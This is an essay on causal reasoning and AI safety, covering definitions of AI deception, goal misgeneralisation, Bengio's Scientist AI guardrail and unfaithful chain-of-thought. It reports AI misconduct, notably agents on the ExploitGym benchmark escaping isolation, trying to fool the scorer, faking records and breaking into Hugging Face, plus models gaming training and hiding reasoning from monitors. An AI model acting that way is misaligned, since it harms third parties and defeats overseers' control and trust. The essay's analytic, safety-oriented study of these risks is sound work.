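By the behavioural definition, a thermostat intends to warm a room, because it turns on the heating when the room is cold but leaves it off if we guarantee that the room will be warm anyway. That is too much to attribute to such a simple device. Ward and colleagues accept that their definition may apply to "a very broad range of systems", but reply that it fits better the more closely a system resembles a rational agent. They prove that the two definitions agree if the agent makes the best decision after every intervention and changes its policy only when it gains by doing so.

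This reply leaves open where intention begins, but assessing risk may not require a sharp boundary. The important question is how many obstacles a system can find a way around. The thermostat adapts to very few changes. If someone closes the valve on the radiator, it won't look for another heater. A capable agent might, and the theorem about robust agents implies that adapting well to a wide range of such changes takes causal knowledge. Everitt, Hammond and colleagues make a related comparison in *Introduction to Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AGI* with an asteroid, which could destroy us but won't resist being pushed off course.

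### Deceiving someone

In 2023, Ward and others used this idea of intention to define deception. As Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, restate the definition, one agent deceives another about a claim if:

1. It intentionally causes the other agent's decision.
2. The other agent falsely believes the claim.
3. It does not believe the claim itself.

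Belief is also defined by behaviour. An agent believes a claim if it acts as though it had seen that the claim was true, and would have acted differently if it had seen that the claim was false.

The factory assistant meets all three conditions when there is a fault. It intends the operator to decide to keep the machine running. She believes that the machine is sound, since she would have stopped it if she had seen the fault. The assistant sends "all clear" whatever it sees, so by this definition it doesn't believe that the machine is sound. A gauge stuck on "all clear" would also mislead her, but it has no intention, because it would show the same thing even if her decision were guaranteed.

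*AI Deception* (2023) uses a broader definition that doesn't depend on the system's beliefs or goals. It counts regular patterns of behaviour as deception if they tend to create false beliefs in users and result from optimising for something other than truth. That definition is sensible for measuring how much people are misled. The causal definition is more useful for predicting what a system will do after we block one way of misleading people, because a system that intends someone to make a particular decision has a reason to look for another way.

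The difference becomes clearer if the operator also checks a temperature log. A fault makes the machine run hot, so she will no longer believe a false "all clear", and a system that only learned to send that message will fail. A system that can reason about interventions can work out that her belief now has two causes, the message and the log, and that it would have to change both. To falsify the log convincingly, it would also need counterfactual reasoning to work out what today's temperatures would have been, with the same weather and workload, if the machine had been sound.

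Sahbane and colleagues tested two ways of preventing deception in tiny games between a signaller and another player. In the first game, the signaller is usually strong, and its best strategy is to act strong even when it is weak, so that the other player won't attack. They first trained the signaller as though its signals had no effect on the other player, which made it honest. But removing the incentive to mislead in this way can also remove the incentive to inform. In the second game, the signaller could score only by giving the other player information, so the same method left it with nothing to learn.

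The other method, called shielding, checked each candidate policy against the definition of deception and rejected the deceptive ones. The signaller then learned the best honest policy in both games. But the check covered every possible situation, which would be impossible for a chatbot.

### Competence with the wrong goal

The factory assistant misled the operator because its developers chose the wrong score. A system can also learn the wrong goal from a correct score. *Goal misgeneralisation* happens when a system remains competent in a new setting but pursues a goal its developers did not intend.

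Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* with CoinRun, a video game in which the player avoids obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the system still got past the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. Ward and colleagues' behavioural test also indicates that getting the coin was not the only reason for the system's behaviour, because the system carried on even when the coin was directly in front of it.

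In the training levels, the coin was always at the end, so "get the coin" and "go to the end" earned the same reward. Moving the coin is an intervention that breaks this association. Placing it at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

Competence can make such a failure worse. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that had to visit coloured spheres in a particular order. In training, it learned to follow an expert that knew the order. When the researchers replaced the expert with a partner that always took a wrong order, the system skilfully followed the partner and kept losing points, although it could see the losses. It would have done better by doing nothing. When the researchers instead turned the system's view upside down, it got stuck, which was a failure of competence and did less harm.

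Better causal reasoning might help a system learn that the coin produces the reward, but it wouldn't necessarily make the system pursue the coin. Langosco and colleagues compare this with evolution, which selected people for having descendants but left them caring more about things like food and love. Many people use contraception even though they understand how reproduction works.

The same causal model can serve any objective. Richens and Everitt prove that a complete causal model of an environment is enough to work out the best policy for any score that depends on the model's variables, including after interventions. The factory assistant could use the same knowledge of the operator to word a warning she will understand or a lie she will believe. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) warns that if a system plans with a faulty model of what is rewarding, improving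 its predictions about the world could make its behaviour worse, because it would pursue the wrong goal more competently.

### What better causal knowledge improves

Better causal knowledge also prevents accidents. A hospital program that adjusted for the severity of patients' illness would recommend the treatment, and its estimate of the treatment's effect would stay correct if the hospital changed its rules for choosing whom to treat.

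In a post on the Alignment Forum, Hobbhahn and Seiler explain why causal models work better when conditions change. Someone who knows that a switch controls the current and that the current controls a lamp needs to revise only one of those links when the power goes out. A system that had learned only correlations might have to relearn how all the variables are correlated. Causal models can also be much smaller. Specifying the probability of every combination of 20 yes-or-no variables takes 1,048,575 numbers, but 124 are enough if the variables fall into four independent groups of five.

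These benefits depend on the causal model being right. Hobbhahn and Seiler point out that a slightly wrong causal model will make wrong predictions outside its training data. They also worry that language models will learn from human writing to infer causes everywhere, as political commentators do after an election. A system with this habit could be more dangerous than one that presented its findings only as correlations, because people might act on its advice.

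### Ability and motive

A model that can work out how to deceive someone may have no reason to do so. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, uses two coin tosses to illustrate the problem of telling whether a system is being deceptive. One toss decides whether the system says it will trade on inside information, and the other decides whether it says it will admit this. A quarter of the time, the system says it will trade and not admit it. This looks deceptive, but the system did not choose the statement for its effect on anyone.

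Shkolnikov proposes comparing false statements that benefit the speaker with ones that don't. A trader who made an illegal profit gains by denying it, whereas a trader who did nothing wrong gains nothing by falsely confessing. A model that is merely inaccurate should make both kinds of false statement, so if a model favours false statements mainly when they benefit it, the benefit is probably part of the reason. In experiments on two families of open models, Shkolnikov found answers that looked deceptive but did not come from the supposed mechanism. However, there was also evidence that what the other party knew could affect whether a model preferred to mislead them.

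The same distinction applies to a model's influence over its own training. Suppose a model has some goal and learns that developers will retrain it if it answers in a certain way. The relevant path is:

answer → training → later behaviour → goal

To exploit this path, the model has to predict how training would change it after each possible answer, which is a question about interventions. It also needs a motive, since a model that aims only to answer the current question well has no reason to protect its later behaviour. Researchers have found that some models reason about how their answers will affect their training, and sometimes change their answers as a result. These findings show the ability and can show a motive under the experiment's conditions, but not how often that motive arises in ordinary use.

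A related danger is reward tampering, in which a system interferes with the process that produces its reward. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) treats this as a possible form of goal misgeneralisation. A system that learned to value the reward itself, instead of the task its developers meant to reward, could have a motive to tamper. It would also need to understand enough about how the reward is produced to work out how to interfere.

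Shkolnikov also asks where a deceptive objective comes from. In one well-known experiment, GPT-4 played an investment manager in a simulation, traded on a tip and hid this from its supervisor. The prompt had supplied the role and the pressure to perform, so the result doesn't show that GPT-4 had developed its own deceptive objective. As Shkolnikov acknowledges, the supervisor would have been misled either way, but the remedy depends on the objective's source. If it comes from the prompt, developers can restrict which roles and objectives users may give the model. If it comes from training, it may appear under many prompts, and developers would have to change the training.

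## Whether a lack of causal reasoning keeps AI systems safe

Some people find it reassuring that AI systems can't reason about causes. If a system can't work out what would follow from its actions, it may give bad advice, but it seems unlikely to outmanoeuvre humanity. As an argument, this runs:

1. An AI system would need genuine causal reasoning to bring about a catastrophe.
2. Current models don't have it.
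3. More training of the same kind won't give it to them.
4. The danger of catastrophe is therefore remote.

The same premises can also be used to argue that if causal reasoning is the one thing current models lack, a breakthrough that supplied it would make them dangerous very quickly. We would have little warning, because all our experience would be with models that lacked this ability.

Both arguments are in trouble if a catastrophe doesn't require genuine causal reasoning, or if models already have a good deal of it.

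### What Pearl infers

Pearl has come close to making both arguments. In his 2023 interview with Mackenzie, he complained that ChatGPT had slowed progress towards general AI, meaning machines with the full range of human intelligence, by drawing resources away from the right approach. Mackenzie suggested that this might be good news, since Pearl was worried about general AI. Pearl said he was torn, and that perhaps it was "a blessing that ChatGPT is so stupid" and that society was so intoxicated with it, because that might keep people from creating a dangerous new species. He was reassured partly by the model's limits and partly by the distraction it caused, which may not last.

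He said dictators and greedy businesses could already use ChatGPT to distort information and control part of a population, and he wanted some regulation. He was more afraid of a machine that could revise its own theories and test the revisions, as scientists do. He feared that dominating the world might be one of the changes it tried, and that it might find this fun and carry on.

By January 2026, Pearl was calling language models "a step", but he thought a fundamental breakthrough was still needed. Sam Harris, the host of Making Sense, mentioned that some people building AI put the chance of disaster at around 20%. Pearl replied that nobody can give such a number, because nobody has a way to predict whether people could control the machine. He also couldn't imagine a design that would guarantee the machine's goals stayed compatible with human survival. Harris described a proposal by the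 computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which a machine is always uncertain about what people want and keeps trying to find out. Pearl thought it was a nice idea but saw nothing to stop a new species of machine from getting around it.

How remote the danger is depends on how hard it would be to add the missing ability. Pearl told Peterman, in *Turing Award Winner*, that language models are good at inferring statistical patterns from limited samples. If someone combined this skill with the mathematics of interventions and counterfactuals, he saw no obstacle to general AI, "with the danger that it presents to us". That mathematics already exists, and Pearl developed much of it. Leban and colleagues have already given language models statistical software and asked them to analyse causal problems with it. So even if more of the same training would never be enough, developers could add the missing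 ability in some other way.

Pearl also told Peterman that he thinks such a machine would go beyond playing with people and turn on them, because to become generally intelligent it would need a baby's urge to feel in control. People would keep acting outside its control, so it might, for example, blackmail them with what it knew about them.

This is less convincing than Pearl's point about combining methods. A biologist can find out how birds navigate, and even move some of them to test a theory, without wanting to control every bird. Curiosity gives a machine a reason to experiment, possibly on people, which is worrying. But wanting to dominate people is a further motive, and Pearl hasn't shown that it comes with the ability to discover causes.

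### Other people who expect a different approach

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner like Pearl, also thinks language models are essentially a dead end. In a lecture that Brown University (2026) reported in April, he called for systems that learn from video, audio and scientific data as well as text. These systems would have world models that predict the result of an action or intervention, and could use the predictions to plan.

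He is much less worried than Pearl. In May, Fortune (2026) reported that he had called the warnings about AI "extremely destructive". He said that a small proportion of high school students were depressed because they had read that AI would take their jobs and cause human extinction. He also advised people not to listen to chief executives, who have an interest in exaggerating the power of their products.

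LeCun may be right about the students and the executives, but a warning can be true even if it frightens people or comes from someone with a financial interest. His criticism of language models also gives no reason to think that their replacement would be safe. He wants to build systems that can predict the effects of their actions, and the argument that AI is safe because it lacks this ability would not apply to them.

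The essay *Foom & Doom 1*, by the AI researcher Steven Byrnes, draws the opposite conclusion from the prospect of a new approach. It describes a scenario associated mainly with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and prominent writer on AI risk. A small team builds a system that seems unimpressive but improves itself into a superintelligence within days, weeks or perhaps months, using very little computing power. The rest of the world has no time to prepare, and humanity soon dies out.

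So three people who doubt that language models are the route to human-level intelligence view the danger very differently. Their doubts can't settle how great the danger is, because that also depends on what might replace or extend those models and how soon.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI tested tens of thousands of AI agents on a hacking benchmark called ExploitGym. Each agent received a program with a known weakness and had to exploit it to retrieve a hidden piece of data. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of these then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They broke into its systems and shared private data from those systems with one another.

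In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) looked into why. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. OpenAI gave them more than 70,000 of the agents' messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning. They couldn't read it all, so they relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

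They found that the attack grew out of an attempt to cheat. Some of the benchmark's tasks were accidentally impossible. Within hours, agents given these tasks had worked out how to produce the flag without using the weakness. But the agents had read the paper describing ExploitGym, and they expected the scorer to also check how they had obtained the flag. They hoped to find clues at Hugging Face about how the scorer worked so that they could fool it.

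The investigators used AI to identify the main motive of each of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. About 60 were mainly trying to understand the scorer or get its code, and about 30 were mainly trying to get solutions or records of other agents' attempts. The investigators didn't have time to check this classification carefully.

The agents were wrong about the scorer. OpenAI's version didn't check how they had obtained the flag, so they could have submitted it for full marks.

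#### How much causal reasoning the agents showed

Much of the agents' written reasoning was about what would change the scorer's verdict. They called the scorer "causal" because they thought it would trace how an agent got its flag. They reasoned that if an agent had already seen the flag illegitimately, a convincing solution later wouldn't help, because the scorer would find the earlier sighting in the agent's record. Some agents therefore warned newcomers not to look at the flag. Their warning relied on a prediction about the effect of an action, which would have been sensible if the scorer had worked as they imagined.

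The agents also ran experiments. The scorer started only after an agent had finished, so no agent could watch its own work being scored. One agent suggested leaving behind automatic alerts that would show the others what the scorer did. Many of these attempts failed, but one revealed the beginning of the command that started the scorer.

In another case, the agents tried to explain why their working environments sometimes crashed and restarted. They first suspected that they were running out of memory, but gave up this explanation when agents using little memory reported the same problem. They then set up monitoring that could distinguish between other explanations. A different agent guessed that Hugging Face might be running the programs the agents had to attack. It sent others to look for a connection, and when they found none, it seemed to lose interest.

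The agents didn't always reason so well. After a few restarts, one agent announced that they followed a regular schedule and told others to prepare for the next wave, which didn't come when the agent predicted. Many agents joined the attack on Hugging Face without a clear idea of how it would help them, hoping only that they would find something interesting to share.

The agents seem to have investigated the problem rather than repeated an explanation from their training text, which can't have described this particular group of agents or the reason their environments were restarting. This is decent evidence that the models can form causal hypotheses about unfamiliar software and drop those hypotheses when the evidence goes against them. It doesn't establish that the reasoning was genuine in the full sense, because nobody has shown that internal states representing the causal structure produced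 the agents' decisions. Their written reasoning may not accurately reflect how they reached those decisions.

#### Whether the harm depended on genuine reasoning

It made no difference to Hugging Face whether the agents' causal reasoning was genuine, because the attack only needed actions that worked. Such actions are relatively easy to find in software, where an agent can try something, find out almost immediately whether it worked, and tell hundreds of others. A group of agents that combined half-remembered techniques with trial and error could have done the same damage.

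Better causal knowledge might even have prevented the attack. The agents attacked another company, Hugging Face, partly because they misunderstood what determined their score. If they had known how the scorer worked, they could have cheated on the benchmark and would have had little reason to target Hugging Face.

Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their assignment, but this rarely stopped them. One reasoned that it should continue because its task was impossible and its peers were already taking part. Another refused to join because the activity was malicious. The investigators found only a handful of agents that considered alerting a person, and none that tried to.

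Someone who accepts the reassuring argument can reply that a break-in isn't a catastrophe. In the period Wijk and colleagues studied, the agents never found a general way to fool the scorer, and Hugging Face eventually shut them out. An AI system trying to take over a country would get far fewer chances to learn from its mistakes, so it would have to predict the results of many actions before taking them.

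That is a reasonable reply, but it then matters how much causal reasoning a catastrophe would take. Current models probably don't have genuine causal reasoning in every subject, but nobody has shown that a catastrophe would require that much. A system would more plausibly need to predict the effects of its actions well enough to carry out a long plan, and the agents in July already had some of that ability, at least with software. The argument is reassuring only if a catastrophe requires a level of ability that current models clearly haven't reached, and its defenders haven't identified such a level.

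### Whether the ability would arrive suddenly

If Pearl is right about combining language models with causal mathematics, someone might add causal reasoning to AI systems all at once. But causal reasoning may instead consist of many skills that improve separately, so a system might be good at explaining crashes years before it was good at explaining illnesses.

*Foom & Doom 1* considers an objection to the idea of a sudden breakthrough, that someone would already have found a much more powerful approach if one existed. Byrnes concedes that it is rare for a very profitable technology to gain enormous new abilities from an idea that could have come many years earlier, but he gives a few examples, including the "torpedo" baseball bat of 2025. However, thousands of researchers weren't looking for a better bat, whereas many people have been trying to give machines causal reasoning, so we should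 expect partial successes before a complete one.

Test scores seem to support both views. On CLADDER's causal puzzles, OpenAI's models improved gradually over several generations, although shortcuts may explain some of the improvement. On the ARC-AGI-3 games, by contrast, the best score rose from almost nothing to over 60% in the six months up to GPT-6 Astra's release.

A sudden rise in a score doesn't necessarily mean that the underlying ability rose suddenly. In 2022, a group of researchers reported that some abilities were missing from smaller language models and appeared abruptly in larger ones, and called these abilities emergent. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the abruptness often came from how researchers scored the tests. For example, a test of adding long numbers might give no credit unless every digit is right. When Schaeffer's team gave partial credit for such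 answers, the improvement looked much smoother.

To see how this happens, suppose a task has 20 steps, a model is equally likely to succeed at each, and the task counts as a success only if every step works:

| Success rate for each step | Success rate for the whole task |
|---|---|
| 70% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 1% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 98% | 67% |

In a chain of 20 equal steps, improving from 70% to 80% on each step hardly changes the final score, but improving from 90% to 98% raises it from 12% to 67%. A jump of that size can therefore come from steady progress, though someone who looked only at the final score might think the model had suddenly acquired a new ability. The games in ARC-AGI-3 aren't chains of 20 equal steps, so this doesn't explain Astra's result.

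This is only partly comforting, because real-world outcomes are often all-or-nothing too. A plan to break into a company may fail completely if one step goes wrong, so the danger can rise abruptly even when the underlying skill improves steadily. But people can see steady progress coming if they measure the individual steps.

Small additions can also greatly improve performance without any change to the model. Switching on written reasoning did this for GPT-5.2 on CLADDER, and adding software for managing observations did it for Astra on ARC-AGI-3. Both models already had most of what they needed, and the additions let them use it. Something similar may happen with dangerous abilities, so what a system can do could change suddenly even if its parts improve gradually.

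### Warning time and safety tests

If the ability improves gradually, we should expect minor incidents before major ones, but these only help as warnings if people recognise them and act in time. OpenAI has said that agents were already using unauthorised message boards during training in May. On 26 June, according to Wijk and colleagues, an agent gained administrator access to an internal OpenAI system where agents were leaving messages for one another. The agents' activity caused an outage on 4 July. OpenAI began a security investigation, paused some evaluations and replaced the system, which erased the messages. OpenAI approved restarting the experiments on 7 July. By the next day, agents were communicating again, and the attack on Hugging Face began three days later.

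A breakthrough might come with even less warning. Developers would have to watch for changes that could supply a missing ability, such as new tools, a longer memory or a module for causal inference, and retest the whole system, not just the model, after each one. In the July incident, the important addition was communication between agents, so a test of one isolated agent would have missed what the group could do. The investigators concluded that the group had reached milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone.

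Safety tests can also depend on a weakness in the system being tested without anyone noticing. The investigators could reconstruct the agents' motives because the agents wrote them down openly and made no apparent effort to disguise their reasoning. The agents put a lot of work into falsifying their records, and about 7% of the transcripts contained at least one faked action, mostly small trials. But they were trying to fool the automated scorer and rarely seemed to think about the people who might read the records later.

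A developer who relies on reading a model's reasoning therefore assumes that the model won't work out who reads it and how they will respond, or won't act on this if it does. Better causal reasoning would make that assumption less safe, whether it came gradually or in a single update. Developers could test the assumption by telling a model exactly how they monitor it and checking whether it starts to hide things. They could also ask a skilled person to play a much more capable model and try to get past the monitoring. If the person succeeds, the monitoring works only because current models are bad at evading it.

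## Whether systems built to explain could be safer

Causal reasoning can help an AI system plan a harmful action, but it can also help another system predict the harm in time to stop it. Yoshua Bengio wants to build a system that would predict such harm but not plan it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, which he and his co-authors published in 2025, calls this system Scientist AI. It would explain events and answer questions about them but have no goals of its own.

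### Theories without goals

Scientist AI has two main parts. A world model proposes causal theories that could explain the data, and an inference machine uses those theories to estimate how probable an answer is. The system gives each theory a weight that depends on how short it is and how well it fits:

weight of a theory ∝ 2^(−length in bits) × P(data | theory)

A theory that takes ten more bits to write down than another has to make the data about a thousand times more probable to get the same weight.

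The system then averages over its theories instead of choosing one. Suppose an AI agent wants to install a patch on a shop's website, and without the patch the site has a 2% chance of crashing this week. One theory, weighted at 80%, is that the patch fixes a fault and lowers the chance to 1%. Another, weighted at 20%, is that it clashes with the payment software and raises the chance to 30%. The average chance of a crash with the patch is 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 30% = 6.8%. A system that used only the more likely theory would report 1% and recommend a patch that more than triples the risk.

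Scientist AI also has to learn from text without believing everything in it, something Zečević and colleagues thought language models fail to do. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of a company announcing that its product is safe. The training data would record only that the company said so, and the system has to weigh all the evidence to judge whether the product is safe.

According to the 2025 proposal, a dangerous agent needs intelligence, ways to affect the world, and goals. Scientist AI has the intelligence, but it can only output probabilities, and its designers try to keep it from acquiring goals. It also retains no memory between questions. It could still help with discovery by suggesting the experiments most likely to distinguish between its theories, and people would then run them.

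### Screening another system's actions

Scientist AI could act as a guardrail by checking each action an agent proposes. It would first consider what the safety rule might mean. For example, a rule against harming the shop's customers may or may not cover losing their saved baskets. Scientist AI would then estimate the probability that the action breaks the rule under at least one plausible reading, and block the action if that probability is too high.

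Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, compare the odds of harm with and without the action. The patch raises the odds of a crash from about 0.020 to 0.073, or 3.6 times. A guardrail that blocks anything that more than doubles the odds would stop it. (The paper uses the logarithm of this ratio.)

The 2025 proposal requires the guardrail to be at least as capable as the agent, because it has to understand what the agent is doing. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) asks why anyone would then use the untrusted agent, and argues that such a filter can't reliably block every harmful prompt. Bengio answers the first point by saying that companies may build agents whether or not it is wise. A guardrail that misses some attacks can still be worth having if it isn't the only protection, and *AI Safety*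 proposes combining it with independent verification and operational controls.

### What LawZero has produced so far

Bengio launched a non-profit, LawZero, in June 2025 to build Scientist AI. LawZero has since secured 300 million Canadian dollars from the Canadian and German governments, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reports that it plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, starting with a guardrail for systems such as Claude and Gemini.

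Its main result so far is the mathematical argument in the 2026 paper, which concerns the part of the system that makes predictions, called the Predictor. Bengio and colleagues reason that to cause a disaster behind a guardrail, a Predictor would have to underestimate danger in many answers, in a coordinated way. They expect few possible Predictors to do this. Training never rewards a Predictor for what happens after people read its answers, so it has no direct reason to favour those few. They derive the bound

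P(training produces a dangerous Predictor) ≤ C × R

When untrained Predictors are grouped by training error, R is the largest share of dangerous ones in any group. C is the most that training can multiply that share. If R were one in a million and C were 100, the probability would be at most one in 10,000.

The inequality follows almost directly from the definitions, so the argument depends on whether C and R are small. The paper gives reasons to think they are, but these are not measurements. One reason for doubt is that a single faulty rule in a neural network often produces the same mistake across thousands of similar cases, so coordinated errors may be more common than if each answer went wrong separately.

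LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) acknowledges that its argument depends on assumptions and says the team has proposed experiments to test them. The argument doesn't cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse or agents that people build on top of the Predictor. The paper specifies what the step separating claims from facts must achieve, but gives no finished algorithm for it.

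### How an explainer could become an agent

An accurate explainer is easy to turn into an agent. Someone could ask it what an agent would do next to achieve some goal, carry out the answer, report the result and ask again. The 2025 proposal acknowledges this and suggests using a second copy of Scientist AI to block dangerous questions and answers, with security measures and laws as further protection. That could stop an ordinary customer, but the system's owner, or a thief who had copied it, could remove the second copy. People can use a causal model to pursue any objective, so an explainer's safety depends partly on who controls it.

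Training a system to predict might also give it goals. If developers rewarded it whenever its forecasts came true, it could learn to make the world more predictable. Even without such a reward, some forecasts fulfil themselves. Suppose a bank's customers will withdraw their money if a trusted system forecasts that the bank will fail, but will leave it there if the system forecasts that the bank will survive. Either forecast would prove accurate, so accuracy alone doesn't determine which one the system gives, even though its forecast determines whether the bank fails.

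Scientist AI's designers have an answer to each problem. They would train the system on a fixed set of data, so that nothing it causes can affect its score. In the bank example, they could ask the system what would happen if someone deleted the forecast before anyone read it. Or the system could treat its own forecast as an intervention and estimate P(bank fails | do(forecast = "survives")), the probability that the bank would fail if the system forecast that it would survive. Separate code, with rules that people can inspect, would then choose which forecast to release.

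Companies may find it hard to follow the rule against rewarding consequences. A company that tries out several versions of a system and keeps the one its customers like best is selecting for consequences, even if each version was trained on fixed data. Bengio and colleagues explicitly rule out choosing between versions by how well they did after release.

Speed and safety also conflict. Bengio and his co-authors think that language models may pick up human goals by imitating human writing, so they want to train the full Scientist AI from scratch. But in the short term they plan to adapt an existing language model as a guardrail, and the 2026 argument wouldn't apply to that guardrail.

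Even if the design works, people may prefer agents. A shop owner would usually rather have a system that fixes the website than one that estimates the probability of a crash. Using Scientist AI as a guardrail partly avoids this problem, because more agents would mean more demand for guardrails. However, each check takes time and money, and the guardrail will sometimes block harmless actions, so a company could gain an advantage over its competitors by switching it off. LawZero itself is now researching how to extend Scientist AI into agents.

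### Theories that people cannot follow

The best theory might be one that nobody understands, though the weighting favours short theories, and Bengio and his co-authors expect these to resemble human science, with a few causes for each effect. Even when people can understand a theory, they may not be able to follow its consequences. The rules of Go fit on a page, yet no one can work out the best move from them, and programs that play well use large neural networks. Similarly, people might understand every theory about the shop's patch without being able to check the 6.8%.

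*AI and World Models* (2026) proposes a related system, Engineer AI, which would have to prove that a device is safe. Ordinary software could check the proof even if it were too long for a person to read. The proof would still assume that the system's world model was right, so people would need to understand and test at least that model.

### Harm compared with what would otherwise have happened

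A guardrail also needs a definition of harm. In 2022, Jonathan Richens, Rory Beard and Daniel Thompson proposed *counterfactual harm*, which compares what happened to a person with what would have happened to the same person under some default, such as no treatment:

harm = average of max(0, outcome under the default − actual outcome)

The maximum with zero means that a benefit to one person can't cancel harm to another. For example, suppose a hospital has 100 severely ill patients and two drugs:

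| | Recover only because of the drug | Stay ill only because of the drug | Total who recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| No drug | – | – | 40 |
| Drug A | 10 | 0 | 50 |
| Drug B | 30 | 15 | 55 |

Drug B has the better average outcome, but it harms 15 patients who would have recovered without it, while drug A harms nobody. We can subtract λ points from a drug's score for each patient it harms, where λ is how much worse it is to cause harm than to fail to help. Drug B then scores 55 − 15λ and drug A scores 50, so we should prefer drug A if λ is more than one third.

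The choice of λ is an ethical question, and so is the choice of default. If drug A were the standard treatment, giving patients nothing would harm ten of them.

As with the severe patients in the hospital example, we can't tell from a trial's recovery rates how many patients drug B harms. If the guardrail in the 2026 paper monitored the share of patients who stay ill, it would approve drug B, because the drug lowers that share from 60% to 45%. To detect the 15 patients the drug harms, the guardrail would have to reason about counterfactuals and have some information about how the drug works.

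### Regret and responsibility

In *The Book of Why* (2018), Pearl and Mackenzie suggested that a machine could use the same kind of comparison to judge its own actions. It would use a causal model to estimate what would have happened had it chosen differently, then compare that with the actual result. They called this regret. Their term concerns one past action, whereas Richens and Everitt use it for an average shortfall. If a medical program gave drug B to a patient who stayed ill, the comparison would count against that choice only if she would have recovered with a different one.

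In 2023, Mackenzie asked Pearl whether he still thought regret could equip a machine to make ethical judgements. Pearl expected future machines to use the logic of counterfactuals to have both regret and responsibility, but he no longer trusted these to restrain the machines. He said a machine might still decide to dominate the world, however well people programmed "the guards of responsibility".

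His doubt is reasonable, because what a machine regrets depends on its goals. A burglar who goes back over a failed break-in may regret only that he left fingerprints. A machine could likewise use counterfactual reasoning to work out that its action made the difference, without caring about the person it harmed.

### Asking a system why it did something

To hold a machine responsible, people would also want to ask it, "Why did you do that?" This question is about causes inside the machine, so knowing a lot about medicine or websites doesn't help answer it.

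In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku model added 36 and 59. One set of internal steps estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit. When asked how it got 95, the model described the standard school method of adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1. This correctly explains why the sum is 95, but the model had not used that method.

Researchers can test a model's explanation of its answer by changing something that affects the answer and checking whether the explanation mentions it. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and an early Claude model prompts that biased them towards a wrong answer. In some prompts, the correct option in every worked example was "A". The biases lowered accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points, and the models usually gave plausible reasons for their wrong answers without mentioning the bias.

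Anthropic ran a similar test in 2025 on models that write out their reasoning before answering. The researchers asked multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note that a Stanford professor favoured a certain option. When the hint changed the model's answer to the suggested one, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time.

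In another experiment, they trained a model in settings where a hint pointed to a wrong answer that earned the reward. The model learned to use the hint more than 99% of the time, but in most of the settings it mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

These models are now old, and newer ones may do better or worse. A model can also use a hint without writing anything down, while a long task may force it to write out more of its reasoning. That may be why the agents that attacked Hugging Face left such a detailed record of their plans. So written reasoning can reveal a bad motive, but the absence of one in the text is only weak evidence that the model has none.

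Models seem to have some access to their own internal states. In a study by Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues that LawZero summarises, researchers blanked out some of a model's internal activity, or added random noise to it, while the model processed one sentence. They then asked the model which sentence they had disturbed. Models with 8 to 32 billion parameters could all tell easily, often with perfect accuracy. Noticing a disturbance is much simpler than knowing what caused an answer, but the result suggests that training could improve models' accounts of themselves.

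Scientist AI would instead make the explanation part of the calculation. For a hard question, a component called the Explainer proposes intermediate statements, such as "the patch changes the payment software". The Predictor estimates how probable each statement is and uses these estimates to reach its answer, so a made-up explanation should make the answer less accurate. But the Predictor can also answer without these statements, and Bengio and colleagues concede that its network might contain beliefs that never appear as statements.

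Suppose Scientist AI approves the patch and the website crashes. Engineers can test its theory of the crash by removing the patch from a copy of the site. To test its account of why it approved the patch, they would have to change the evidence it received or its internal states and see whether its decision changes as the account implies.
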